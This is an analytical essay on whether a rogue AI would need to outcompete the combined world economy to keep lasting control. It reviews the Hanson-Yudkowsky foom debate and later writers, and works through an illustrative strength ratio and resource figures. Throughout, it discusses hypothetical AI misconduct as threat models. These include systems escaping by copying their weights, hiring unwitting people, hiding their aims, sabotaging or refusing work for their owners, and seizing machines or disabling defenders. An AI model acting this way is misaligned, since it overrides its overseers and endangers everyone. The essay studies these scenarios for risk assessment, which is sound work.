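# Would a lasting AI takeover have to outcompete the whole world economy?

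## What the claim means and where it came from

Some economists, and other writers who reason as economists do, hold that an AI system that escaped human direction could keep control of the world only if it were stronger than everyone else combined. Such a system might have copied itself onto computers that it rents or has broken into, and it might have some money and a few people working for it who don't know whom they are working for. It would face governments and their armies, the companies that own most of the world's computers, banks, police, several billion other people, and every AI system that still does what its owner wants. The escaped system may well be smarter than any single person opposing it, but on this view that is not enough, because it would have to beat all its opponents combined.

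People who worry about AI often move quickly from "smarter than any human" to "able to rule humans". The claim is an objection to that step, and its strength depends on what "rule" and "everyone else" mean.

### Rogue AI, takeover and lasting control

A rogue AI is an AI system, or a group of them acting as one, that pursues its own aims against the people whose job is to direct it. The definition includes "acting as one" because companies today run many separate copies of the same model. A company trains a model and stores it as a very large file of numbers, called weights. To serve customers, it loads that file onto many machines in data centres, which it owns or rents, and starts separate copies for separate tasks, such as drafting a contract or finding a bug. The copies have the same weights, but by default they have different instructions and no shared memory, and the owner of the machines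 can switch them off.

So "the AI" is rarely one thing in one place. A rogue AI might be a handful of copies that had got onto outside machines, or thousands of copies that stayed in the company's data centres and coordinated against the company. Many capable copies working for different people would not count as "the AI". Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, pointed out that all the copies of an AI program together could outdo the rest of humanity without anyone controlling the world, because different parties across society might control the copies. She thought this was the usual outcome when a new technology arrives.

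A takeover happens when a rogue AI gains the power to decide what happens in the world even if everyone else opposes it. "Everyone else", or "the rest of the world", means every state, firm, person and AI system that is not part of the rogue AI. An AI that released a plague and perished with its victims would have caused a catastrophe but not a takeover.

Lasting control continues after everyone else has recovered, rebuilt and renewed their opposition. Suppose a rogue AI shut down the power grids of several countries and dictated terms to their governments for two weeks. That would be a seizure, but the control would last only if the AI were still in charge after engineers had restored the grids, other companies had trained new AI systems to hunt for it, and everybody had learned how the attack worked. The economists' claim is strongest about lasting control and weaker about a temporary seizure.

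### From UberTool to Microsoft

The argument took shape in late 2008, when Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI, debated the local explosion, or "foom", in a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. In a foom, one initially small AI project quickly becomes more capable than the rest of the world put together. Yudkowsky thought this was a serious prospect, while Hanson thought it very unlikely. The posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), open with a business example. Hanson asks the reader to imagine a venture capitalist considering a plan from a firm named UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. The firm plans to keep the improvements to itself and go on improving until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson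 asks what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could be tools for making better tools, and in 1968 his team gave a famous demonstration of windows, hypertext and video conferencing. He then lost most of his funding, and his team dispersed without displacing anyone. Hanson argued that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones. Those come from a large community of builders and users, which no small team can keep to itself.

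Yudkowsky replied by asking how Engelbart's case differed from earlier world takeovers that he thought had succeeded, such as the rise of human brains. He answered that brains had a cumulative advantage that Engelbart's tools lacked, and that what matters is how fast a competitor can use its output to improve itself further. Hanson agreed that history contains lopsided victories, since the form of life now on Earth seems to have wiped out every trace of any other. But he argued that latecomers to farming and industry fared far better, mainly because information had come to leak more easily. One failed laboratory is weak evidence about what a self-improving AI would do, and neither man treated it as more than a starting point for discussion. Their underlying disagreement was about whether AI would resemble industry, where rivals copy the leader, or the first brains, which rivals could not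 copy.

Most later writers use a term from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), "decisive strategic advantage", which Grace summarizes as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". Whether a project gets one depends on its lead over the next project, and so on the speed of progress. If progress accelerates, a project that starts only a little behind the leader may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* page notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not do so now. A rogue AI would likewise face the world of its own day, which would have a good deal of AI in it. The page adds that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, since it may require safety from future attacks as well as present ones. This requirement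 is close to the idea of lasting control.

Grace's reading group also published a dissent by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He wrote that new technologies usually spread through society or at most stay within one country or coalition, because a small group with a lead still does research more slowly than the whole world. For a team with a billion-dollar budget to outcompete the rest of the world, its lead would have to amount to something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity, which he called conceivable but unlikely. In the comments he noted that even a 10,000-fold increase would give the team only ten trillion dollars of output, when the world was producing somewhat under eighty trillion, and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

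Hanson criticised Bostrom's book in a 2014 post. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, he described the explosion scenario as one in which a small team's AI becomes more effective than the entire rest of the world at theft or innovation, and said that it reminded him of a comic-book villain's plot. Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces the passage. Hanson restated his position in 2017 in Overcoming Bias' *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, and in 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he again disputed that AI would arrive both very quickly and in a very concentrated way. He later told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, that small parts of the world find it hard to grow much faster than the world does, because they grow mainly by trading with it. Shapira answered that some groups are left out of this shared growth. Apes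 are outside it, he said, and horses dropped out once people stopped needing them for transport. The objection is fair, since Hanson's pattern covers parties that have something to sell one another, and a rogue AI might come to need nothing that humans sell.

By the mid-2020s the argument had spread well beyond Hanson. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made it in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that there is a long continuum between an agent with no power and one that could easily take over the world, and that Microsoft is somewhere in the middle, since nobody could simply switch it off but it could not conquer the world. They expect AI systems to pass through the same middle stretch, able to resist control in some circumstances but not in others, while people notice problems and correct them. All three work at Mechanize, a company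 that aims to automate jobs with AI, so they have a stake in the answer. The Microsoft example is the weaker part of their argument, because Microsoft consists of some two hundred thousand employees, most of whom would refuse to join a coup, while copies of a single model might not refuse.

### What makes it an economist's argument

These writers share three habits of thought. First, they count total resources. Christiano asked what the team's budget was and what it would have to be multiplied by, where a computer scientist might ask how a system scores against a human expert. Second, they expect rivals to respond. Hanson describes the rest of the world as also innovating, stealing, and guarding against theft while the AI improves, and some of the parties doing so are other AI systems. Third, they always compare the AI with everyone else. A reader of *The bullseye framework*, an online essay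 against AI doom, commented that the chance of a rogue agent, human or machine, gaining control of the world depends mostly on its capabilities relative to those of the other agents, whatever their absolute level.

Holden Karnofsky, who thinks the danger is real, applies the same test in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He argues that an attack by AI systems could succeed "against the combined forces of the entire world", by which he means a literal defeat that leaves people dead, enslaved or forcibly contained. But he imagines a huge population of AIs attacking, whereas Hanson imagines one project that started small. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two camps is about which attacker to expect, and someone could consistently believe both that a single escaped system would lose and that most of the world's AI systems, acting together, would win.

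People often make two other arguments alongside this one. The first is that an AI would not want to take over, perhaps because it would gain more from trade than from conquest. That argument is about motive, which is separate from strength, since a rogue AI could want to take over and still be too weak to keep control, and one that was strong enough might not try. The second argument is that an AI has no body and so cannot do much in the physical world. The usual replies are that it could pay people, deceive them, or operate machines. Those replies may well be right, but they do not answer the economists' claim, because an AI with a million hired workers would still face a world of billions. Karnofsky accordingly treats the lack of a body and the balance of power among many AI systems as separate objections.

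### Outproducing and overpowering

"Stronger than everyone else put together" can mean two things, and the argument changes character depending on which.

On one reading, the rogue AI has to control more of the capacity to produce goods, research and weapons than the rest of the world combined. UberTool planned to do this without violence, by getting its costs so low that nobody could compete. Christiano's 10,000-fold figure also measures this advantage in productive capacity.

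On the other reading, the rogue AI only needs to be able to overpower everyone else, by winning if it comes to a fight or by stopping others from doing what would threaten it. In a comment on Grace's post, diegocaleiro raised this point against Christiano, arguing that a project would not need half the world's output if it could overpower a well-chosen part of the world, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal faster than the world economy grows. Christiano replied that theft only works for an AI that is better at it than the rest of the world. He thought AI seemed better suited to production than to war, which also takes heavy investment in personnel and equipment. He also thought others were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets by force than such a firm was to plunder the world without serious repercussions. He conceded that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably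 well in all-out conflict against a completely unprepared world, but said he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible.

Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* uses the overpowering reading in its definition. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it has the ability, and plausibly the will, to halt everyone else's development of stronger technology while continuing its own. The definition doesn't mention the size of anyone's economy. Pimpale's historical parallel is the period from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s, when the United States could deliver atomic bombs and the Soviet Union could not yet retaliate in kind. Some senior American officers wanted a preventive war, but Eisenhower balked at the number of people it would kill.

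Grace's commenters disagreed about whether it would have worked. One thought the United States could have dominated the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory and army, and most of its manufacturing, in 1941 and 1942, and would not have collapsed over a few cities. A third said that keeping domination would have been very hard. More importantly, Grace observed that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that no small group inside the project could easily have done the same. The best-known case in which one side could perhaps have overpowered everybody therefore involved an enormous side, and is little evidence about what a small one could do.

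The two readings need different evidence. On the first, a rogue AI must outproduce the world. Facts about growth bear directly on this claim, such as how slowly small teams pull ahead and how quickly their ideas leak, but the claim is false if a smaller side can ever hold down a larger one for good. On the second reading, a rogue AI must only be able to overpower the world. This is close to true by definition, since ruling against everyone's opposition means being stronger than that opposition, but it implies nothing about how large the AI must be. Concluding from Engelbart's laboratory or Christiano's billion dollars that a small AI could not rule the world requires the further premise that the side with fewer resources loses.

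## The argument, premise by premise

The economists need other premises besides the claim that the side with fewer resources loses. Most of them appear in Hanson's 2017 Overcoming Bias post. It is the fullest statement of the argument, although the premises are unnumbered and scattered through the post.

### What a small team would have to become

Hanson begins with organisations. Firms, cities and nations are far more powerful than any individual, and he thinks they are smarter too, yet people mostly keep them under control without knowing much about how they work inside. He credits law, competition, social norms and politics. People whom an organisation has harmed can sue it or its owners, and can stop dealing with it. Bystanders gain standing with their associates by punishing it for breaking norms. Political coalitions shut it out, and governments then act against it. He concedes that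 these restraints sometimes fail, as wars and revolutions show, but no organisation has so far destroyed the world. He sees no clear reason why the restraints should stop working once organisations have AI inside them.

His one exception is a party that becomes stronger than everyone who might restrain it. In the foom scenario, a small team finds a big improvement to the overall design of its AI system. The improved system helps the team quickly find several more, while other teams and their AI systems improve much less. Alternatively, the system crosses some size threshold beyond which it can do far more than its size would suggest. Either way, it becomes more effective than the rest of the world at theft, innovation, or some mixture of the two. Theft here includes stopping others from stealing back, and innovation means making the AI better at a wide range of mental tasks with the same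 resources. The AI's resources then grow until they outweigh everyone else's, and the whole process takes hours to months.

The AI has to outcompete a world that keeps innovating and guarding itself. An AI that could break into any bank today would not meet this standard, because banks would change their defences, police and other AI systems would go after the money, and other thieves would copy the method. Hanson also lists beliefs that are not enough to make the scenario likely: that machines might become much smarter than humans, that they might do so soon, and that a world full of smart machines might grow far faster than ours. Someone could accept all of that and still doubt that one team, tiny on a global scale, would quickly become vastly better than everyone else at improving its own abilities.

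The comparison with organisations is imperfect because some of the restraints work only on someone a court can fine or jail. A court can bankrupt the company that made a rogue AI, but by then the company no longer directs it. The remaining restraints are refusing to deal with the AI, if people can recognise it, and using force against it. Hanson's restraints would therefore work best against a rogue AI that everyone could identify.

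### Why one project would pull ahead of all the others

Hanson had raised the main difficulty three years earlier, in an Overcoming Bias review of Bostrom's book. Bostrom imagines a single project whose system first matches a typical human adult, then does most of the work of improving itself, and then matches the combined intellect of humanity. He thinks this whole process is more likely to take days, months or a few years than decades. The world economy was taking about fifteen years to double. Hanson asks "what exactly gives one small project such a huge advantage" when everyone else is already trying to innovate as well as they can.

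The usual answer is feedback, since better software makes it easier to write still better software. Hanson replies that the feedback helps everybody, so if it works nearly as strongly outside the project as inside, the project gains little on the rest. The project could keep its improvements secret, but then it would have nothing to sell and no revenue to grow on. He made this point about trade again to Shapira in 2024. His other reason extends the lesson he drew from Engelbart. He thinks of intelligence as an average over many mental tasks, each of which draws on many separate skills or "modules", and he doubts that a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons or rockets could produce better versions of thousands of these modules.

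Hanson compares superintelligence to industry. Someone in the year 1000 who heard that a powerful thing called "industry" was coming, and that it involved iron and coal, might have pictured a blacksmith forging it in his workshop, then taking it to the city square and ordering everyone to bow. Industry was instead spread across thousands of places, took thousands of people to run, and depended on thousands of inventions. He thinks superintelligence will be similar, with no single place where one project could improve it.

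Large language models have weakened part of this picture. In 2022 Hanson observed, in Overcoming Bias' *Foom Update*, that fairly simple architectures trained on very large datasets performed impressively on a wide range of tasks. One training run improves many abilities at once, so it is roughly the single place to improve intelligence that he had thought did not exist. A thief can also copy a trained model as a file, which nobody could do with a steelworks. But the file is useless without machines to run it, and those are spread across many places and owners. Rivals can also train models the same way. Hanson noted in 2022 that the very best systems were not much better than the second and third best, which he took as weak evidence against one system running away from the rest. The blacksmith example is still a good warning about a lone inventor, but it is a poorer guide to a company that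 already owns a large part of the world's computing power.

A reader replied to the 2014 post that the fastest changes come from reorganising what already exists. Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century physician, cut deaths in his hospital by having doctors wash their hands, and Malcolm McLean changed world trade by shipping goods in standard boxes. On this view an AI would need only better questions, not better modules. The examples show that one person's idea can have effects out of proportion to the resources it required. But neither man came close to ruling anything with his idea, because other hospitals and shipping lines were free to copy it and eventually did.

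Hanson's evidence suggests that innovation in general is not very lumpy, meaning that only a small part of progress comes in a few large jumps. In his 2019 conversation with AI Impacts, he said that the most cited academic papers account for a fairly small share of citations in every field. He also recalled a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, in which the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement. He admitted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, was a lump, but thought it was in line with seventy years of lumps in computing. He said that evidence of important design differences between human and other primate brains could change his mind. These patterns describe whole fields, and a field can advance smoothly while one project stays a year ahead of the others throughout. How much advantage that year gives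 the project depends on how fast the field is moving.

Hanson (2023), in *AI risk, again*, drew on the same pattern to explain why the world economy has doubled at a fairly steady rate. He wrote that innovations are "typically tiny compared to the world economy" (quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical reply). He expected that AI might one day make the economy double every few months, but he denied that the gains would all go to one place.

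Later that year, in *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023), an essay for Quillette, he put the chance of the foom scenario at much less than one per cent. He argued that it requires a technology that arrives in one big jump, improves abilities across the board and stays secret inside one project for a long time. Each of these is rare, and the combination is rarer still. The AI must also start to pursue its own goals, those goals must change radically as it grows, and its owners, who test and monitor it, must fail to notice.

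The estimate is larger if the conditions tend to occur together. If, for illustration, each of the three technological conditions held in one case out of ten and they were independent, all three would hold in one case in a thousand. If a big jump always brought broad improvement with it, all three would hold in one case in a hundred. A reader of the essay objected that a system able to improve itself would probably meet the first two conditions together. A commenter on *What are reasonable AI fears?* added that the goals need not change, since an AI could have the wrong goals before it grew, and that people were already building AI systems that act on their own. Both objections are sound and raise the estimate, but neither affects the condition that matters most to the economists, that nobody else gets the technology in time.

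In the same essay, Hanson took more seriously the danger of what he calls a "grabbier" revolution, in which a coalition of many AIs and their allies would seize other people's property and most humans might die. Any coalition might try this if it thought it had a "sufficient temporary majority of force". He thinks such revolutions are rare because whoever starts one risks legal punishment and has to fear becoming the target of the next. Hanson therefore accepts that AI could take over, but he believes that one small project could not do it alone and that even a large coalition would need more force than everyone else, if only for a while.

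### How power is usually spread

Matthew Barnett, one of the three Mechanize writers, has argued for a similar conclusion without any theory of innovation. He notes that the distributions of wealth among individuals, power among nations and revenue among businesses mostly resemble a Pareto distribution, in which a few holders have a great deal and most have little. But a single holder rarely has more than about 80 per cent of the total. He concludes that, before considering the details of AI, we should think it unlikely that one AI could easily take over a world containing other AIs of comparable power. To the reply that the AIs might band together against people, he answers that their ability to cooperate will grow gradually, so people will see the danger coming.

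Barnett uses reference-class forecasting, which means asking how often similar things have happened before. This is a reasonable way to begin, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects a single winner. But the argument is weaker than his three lists make it look. Wealth, national power and revenue all belong to one interconnected human world, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. The holders are all people or groups of people, with roughly the same abilities. The result also depends on where one draws the boundary. No country has 80 per cent of the world's armed force, but most states have nearly all the armed force within their own borders, and some have kept it for centuries.

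One reader asked Barnett why the distribution of power among biological species should not count as well. The question is a good one because humans, one species among millions, decide what happens to nearly all the others that they can see. Hanson argued in the 2014 review that human brains are not very different from those of other primates, but different enough for people to pass on innovations to one another, which let them outcompete the rest. If he is right, the winner was a whole population that shared what it learned, and no single human ever held that kind of power. This gives the economists some support if the rogue AI is one system working in secret, but less if it is a great many copies that share improvements with one another more easily than people do.

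The species comparison is about as good as Barnett's, and choosing between them requires settling the question in dispute. Power will probably stay spread out if AI systems relate to their rivals roughly as firms relate to other firms, but probably not if one group of AIs is to everyone else as humans are to chimpanzees. Barnett's comparison fits a world with several AI developers close behind one another, but it is little guide to what would happen if one of them got far ahead. He does not treat it as conclusive. He thinks past revolutions are also a reasonable reference class, and he put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next fifty years at perhaps 10 per cent. That is well above Hanson's figure, partly because Hanson was estimating only the foom scenario.

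### Five premises

Hanson and Barnett get to their conclusions by different routes, but the argument they share needs five premises:

1. A rogue AI starts with a tiny share of the world's resources.
2. When two sides fight for control, the side with more resources wins.
3. The rest of the world will use its resources against the rogue AI.
4. The rogue AI cannot outgrow the rest of the world before the rest of the world responds.
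5. A seizure of power lasts only if the rogue AI stays stronger than everyone else.

To keep control, a rogue AI has to stay stronger than its opponents (premise 5). Its opponents are everyone else (premise 3), and being stronger means having more resources (premise 2). So a rogue AI can keep control only if it outcompetes the rest of the world combined. Someone who expects an AI to do that can accept this conditional claim. To predict that a rogue AI will not keep control, the economists have to add that it starts with very little (premise 1) and cannot make up the difference in time (premise 4).

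Yudkowsky's old disagreement with Hanson was over premise 4, since he thought a self-improving AI might well outgrow everyone. Some people still think so. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes defends a version of a scenario he recalls being commonly discussed a decade or two ago, in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within a very short time. Premise 4 can also be challenged without assuming such fast growth. Its wording is "before the rest of the world responds", and if governments take months to agree that anything is wrong, even a slowly growing AI has a chance.

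Other pessimists deny that the rogue AI would start small. Karnofsky imagines a huge population of AI systems already working throughout the economy. A reader of Overcoming Bias argued similarly that takeover does not need foom, because AI systems could hide their real aims while people hand them large amounts of power. The rogue AI would then start with much of what the defenders had expected to use against it. On this view, the AI must still meet the economists' requirement, but people will help it do so. The AI systems would have to act together, though, since AIs with different aims would compete with each other for power.

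There are two replies to the premise that the side with more resources wins. A rogue AI might get more out of each computer, weapon or dollar than its opponents do. It might also attack a single point of failure, a component whose loss stops many others from working. An army without fuel or communications still counts toward the world's resources, but it can't do much. Pessimists also dispute the premise that the rest of the world would oppose the AI. They reply that the rest of the world has never acted as one body, and that states which distrust each other may stay neutral, or even help the AI in return for protection from a rival.

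The last premise follows from what lasting control means. Pessimists can accept it and still say that staying ahead is easy after winning once. A rogue AI that had taken over could stop everyone else from building new weapons or training new AIs, and would then need only enough strength to control a weakened world. The economists have to show that this suppression would take a lot of resources.

Barnett also argues that an AI would have reason to avoid war, because war is wasteful and trade would benefit it more. *Will AI and humanity go to war?* replies that rational parties usually go to war because they have poor information about each other's strength or can't trust each other's promises, and that both problems are especially likely between AIs and humans. This dispute doesn't affect any of the five premises.

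### A strength ratio

Each of these replies can be partly true, and a simple ratio helps track how much of the argument still holds if they are. The ratio is only an illustration with invented numbers, and it doesn't come from a published model.

Call the rogue AI's share of the world's usable resources s, so that everyone else has 1 − s. Let e be its effectiveness, meaning how much it achieves in a conflict with each unit of resources compared with the defenders. If e is 2, it does twice as much with the same computers and money. Let a be participation, the fraction of the rest of the world's resources that people actually use against the AI. Let d be the disabled share, the fraction of the defenders' resources that is out of action because something they depend on has failed or the AI has captured it. Then

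strength ratio = (e × s) / (a × (1 − d) × (1 − s))

The top is the rogue AI's effective strength and the bottom is the defenders'. Above 1, the rogue AI is the stronger side.

The economists' claim is the simplest case, in which the AI uses its resources exactly as well as everyone else (e = 1), all the rest of the world opposes it (a = 1), and nothing is out of action (d = 0). The ratio is then s / (1 − s), which is above 1 only when s is above 50 per cent. A rogue AI with one per cent of the world's resources would face opponents 99 times as strong. Barnett's threshold of 80 per cent is stricter than necessary, since an AI with that share would be four times as strong as everyone else combined.

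A simple case shows why Hanson separates theft from innovation. Suppose the world has 100 units of resources and the rogue AI has 10. If the AI produces new resources while everyone else's stay constant, it has to add 80 units to match the other 90. If it steals, it needs only 40, because each unit it gains is one its opponents lose. Theft is therefore faster, as long as the AI can keep what it takes.

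In general, the two sides are equal when the AI's share of the world's resources is s = a(1 − d) / (e + a(1 − d)). If the AI is five times as effective as the defenders and nothing else changes, it needs about 17 per cent. If instead only a fifth of the world's resources go into the fight, it again needs about 17 per cent. If half of the defenders' resources are out of action, it needs 33 per cent. An economist could say of each figure that no small AI project will ever have that much. But if all three happen together, the share falls to about 2 per cent, because the advantages multiply. Showing that each of the pessimists' replies is insufficient on its own therefore does not yet defend the conclusion.

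The same arithmetic shows how an AI could seize control without keeping it. Suppose a rogue AI has 20 per cent of the world's resources and ordinary effectiveness, everyone else opposes it, and it has disabled nine tenths of the defenders' resources. The ratio of its resources to the defenders' working resources is 2.5, and the AI is in charge. Once engineers have repaired everything, d, the disabled fraction, returns to zero and the ratio falls to 0.25. To stay in control, the AI would have to prevent the repairs or use its time in charge to take a much larger share of the world's resources.

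The ratio treats farmland, soldiers and computers as interchangeable and gives the balance at only one moment. Its biggest simplification is to treat its terms as independent, when in a real conflict they would affect one another. Suppose 40 per cent of the rest of the world's resources are in the fight, and the AI then disables a quarter of the rest of the world's resources, committed or not. If participation stays the same, the defenders drop from 0.4 to 0.3. But an attack on that scale might frighten neutral countries into joining and raise participation to 80 per cent, which would put the defenders at 0.6, stronger than before the attack. It might just as easily frighten some countries into surrender. Effectiveness would change too, because defenders who share what they know about the AI's methods would learn to counter them faster than defenders who keep it to themselves.

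## How small a rogue AI is, and whether it could outgrow the rest

To calculate the strength ratio, we need s, the rogue AI's share of the world's resources. Nobody can look up s, because it depends on which AI escapes and what that AI takes with it. Everyone else's resources are easier to measure.

### What everybody else has

The International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) forecasts that world output will be about $126 trillion in 2026 at market exchange rates, up from $118 trillion in 2025. A rogue AI with a tenth of one per cent of that would have an income of $126 billion a year. World output is $223 trillion if the figure is adjusted for a dollar buying more in poor countries than in rich ones. The lower figure is the better guide to what an AI could buy, because the AI would pay world prices for chips, while the higher one is closer to what the defenders could raise,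 since governments pay soldiers and engineers local wages.

The world spends only a small part of its output on armed force. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, put military spending in 2025 at $2.89 trillion, or 2.5 per cent of world output. The United States, China and Russia together accounted for 51 per cent of it. If a rogue AI put everything it had into a fight while all governments kept to their peacetime budgets, it would match their yearly spending once it had about 2.4 per cent of world output. In practice it would need more than this to match them, because armies also own weapons from decades of earlier budgets, and frightened governments spend more.

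An AI company's income is small compared with world output. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that he would not be very surprised to see OpenAI take in $100 billion a year, but that something like $500 billion would change his mind about how fast AI was advancing. Those sums are about 0.08 and 0.4 per cent of world output in 2026, and these percentages overstate the company's share of output because revenue includes what it pays its suppliers.

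Computing power probably matters more to a rogue AI than money does, because it determines how many copies can run and how fast. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the world's total AI computing power is equivalent to about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the total.

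OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use from cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. A rogue AI that took over every machine these five developers use would therefore probably still have less than half of the world's AI computing power. Some of the remaining machines may run the same companies' models for other customers, which would make the rogue AI's position somewhat better.

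### What one escaped system would have

*Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* (Xu and Shulman, 2021) is the best-known attempt to estimate what an escaped AI is worth. In its example, a company named Alpha spends a trillion dollars training Alice, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do more or less any mental work a person can. Alice escapes by copying itself onto the internet. Xu and Shulman doubt the usual story, in which Alice then outcompetes Alpha because Alpha has to pay an "alignment tax", the cost of keeping its own copies of Alice working for it. Alpha would start with between 100 and 1,000,000 times Alice's resources, so the tax would have to be very large for Alice to end up with much of the world.

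A developer with OpenAI's share of computing power today uses the equivalent of 2 to 3 million H100s. At the bottom of the range, Alice has a millionth of that, or two or three chips, which may be too few to run even one copy of a large model. At the top, it has a hundredth, or 20,000 to 30,000 chips, which is 0.1 to 0.15 per cent of the world total. Assuming a starting share of 0.1 per cent therefore favours Alice, since it is near the top of the range.

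Xu and Shulman compare Alice to a rogue employee with $100 million at a trillion-dollar hedge fund, which has ten thousand times as much. If cheating lets the employee grow twice as fast, they say, catching up takes 13 years. A commenter named Hoagy pointed out that this depends on what "twice as fast" means. Thirteen years is right if the employee's wealth doubles each year relative to the fund's, because ten thousand is a little more than thirteen doublings. But if the fund earns 5 per cent a year and the employee 10 per cent, Hoagy calculated that it takes 189 years. The correct figure is about 198, since the fund keeps growing too. Hoagy added that money managers have grown much faster than in either case by attracting other people's capital. A small party rarely catches a big one by earning a better return on its own savings, and when it does catch up quickly, it has usually been given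 other people's money or taken it.

Xu and Shulman argue that the employee's real asset is knowledge of the fund's trading strategies, which another fund would pay for. That knowledge might be worth closer to 10 per cent of the fund than 0.01 per cent. Alice is in a similar but stronger position, because it consists of its weights, which Alpha spent a trillion dollars to produce and which Alice could sell to a competitor, Beta.

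Their estimate of the price assumes that a monopoly on Alice is worth one to three times the cost of training, that competition between Alpha and Beta halves the profits, and that Beta expects to win between 10 and 50 per cent of the market. They conclude that the weights are worth between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion to Beta. The lower figure includes the halving, but the upper one leaves it out and should be $750 billion. Ben Pace, another commenter, also doubted the halving, because two sellers can undercut each other until hardly any profit is left. Xu answered that he wasn't sure how this works out in practice, and that supplying one more copy of software costs very little. That low cost supports Pace's point and suggests a low price for Alice.

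If Alice got the full $1.5 trillion, it could buy less than 0.4 per cent of the world's factories, machines, buildings and other productive physical capital, which is worth about $400 trillion. With $50 billion it could buy about 0.01 per cent. Alice also can't easily sell twice, since Beta would pay much less for something Alice might sell to a third company the next day, and any buyer has to consider the risk of running Alice in its data centre. Still, the sale might help Alice more than the money, because Beta would then be running copies of Alice on its own machines.

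Xu and Shulman think Alice's weights could sell for a fair part of the world's wealth if investors see AGI coming. They borrow an argument from Paul Christiano. If somebody can raise a sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half as much to train an AI that would merely transform the economy, and collecting six months of enormous profits. Investors who reason this way bid up the price of chips and researchers until training a powerful model returns perhaps three times its cost instead of thirty. AI then makes up much of the economy, and Alice's weights are worth a great deal. But the same argument implies that other people already have AI systems nearly as good as Alice, so Alice would have the least advantage over its opponents in the world where its weights would sell for the most.

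Two other commenters, Donald Hobson and Daniel Kokotajlo, rejected the whole exercise, arguing that an AI could steal or sabotage what it doesn't own. Their objection is about e, the AI's effectiveness, and it can be true even if s is tiny.

### Which AI systems count as the rogue AI

Alice is small because it is one escaped copy, or a few. Holden Karnofsky instead considers the AI systems that a company runs on purpose. His Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* relies on the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. He calculated in 2022 that if human-level AI arrived around 2036, its maker could use the computing power it had needed for training to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than a hundred times the personnel of the American armed forces, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.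 He imagines these copies earning money, renting more machines and finding ways to run more copies on each machine, until there are billions.

Nobody has that much computing power yet. To run 300 million copies on the 2 to 3 million chips that OpenAI used at the end of 2025, each chip would have to run 100 to 150 of them. Whether it could depends on the size of the model and how much work each copy does. If a chip could run ten copies (an illustrative number), a developer of OpenAI's size could run 20 to 30 million, and all the AI chips in the world could run about 200 million. Those 200 million copies would be a big workforce, but 85 to 90 per cent of them would be on chips that the developer does not use.

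AIs can also be numerous without controlling many resources. Copies running in Google's data centres use Google's electricity and chips, and Google can switch them off. Karnofsky acknowledges that if everyone realised what was happening, people could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are, so the AIs would first need some property of their own where they could run safely. He thinks they could get it by recruiting people to rent it for them, or by disguising what a company's servers are doing.

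Kokotajlo raised an intermediate case in his reply to Xu and Shulman, in which Alpha still has its own copy of Alice, but that copy might refuse to work or quietly sabotage Alpha's plans. He thought Alice would probably win if no amount of money could make the company's copy work properly. In the earlier example with 100 units of resources, suppose Alice has 1 unit, everyone else has 99, and 40 of those 99 are useless without copies of Alice. If the copies refuse to work, the defenders still have 59 usable units against Alice's 1. If the copies instead take over the machines they run on and join Alice, Alice becomes a serious opponent, with 41 units against 59. A rogue AI therefore has a real chance on size alone only if many other systems defect and bring the resources they are running with them.

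Ege Erdil, another of Mechanize's founders, is on the economists' side, but he told Patel that he expects AI to drive most of the economy eventually, and that if the systems somehow coordinated on taking over, "they could probably do it". He gave several reasons to think this wouldn't happen. The one that bears on size is that AIs may not form a group at all. He asked why the young people in the economy don't coordinate against everyone else. Patel replied that many AIs are copies of one another, and that it should be easier for them to deal with each other than with people.

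Patel also relayed an argument that doesn't depend on the attackers being united. During the conquest of Mexico, Hernán Cortés had to turn back and fight a Spanish fleet that had come to arrest him, but the Spanish still conquered Mexico.

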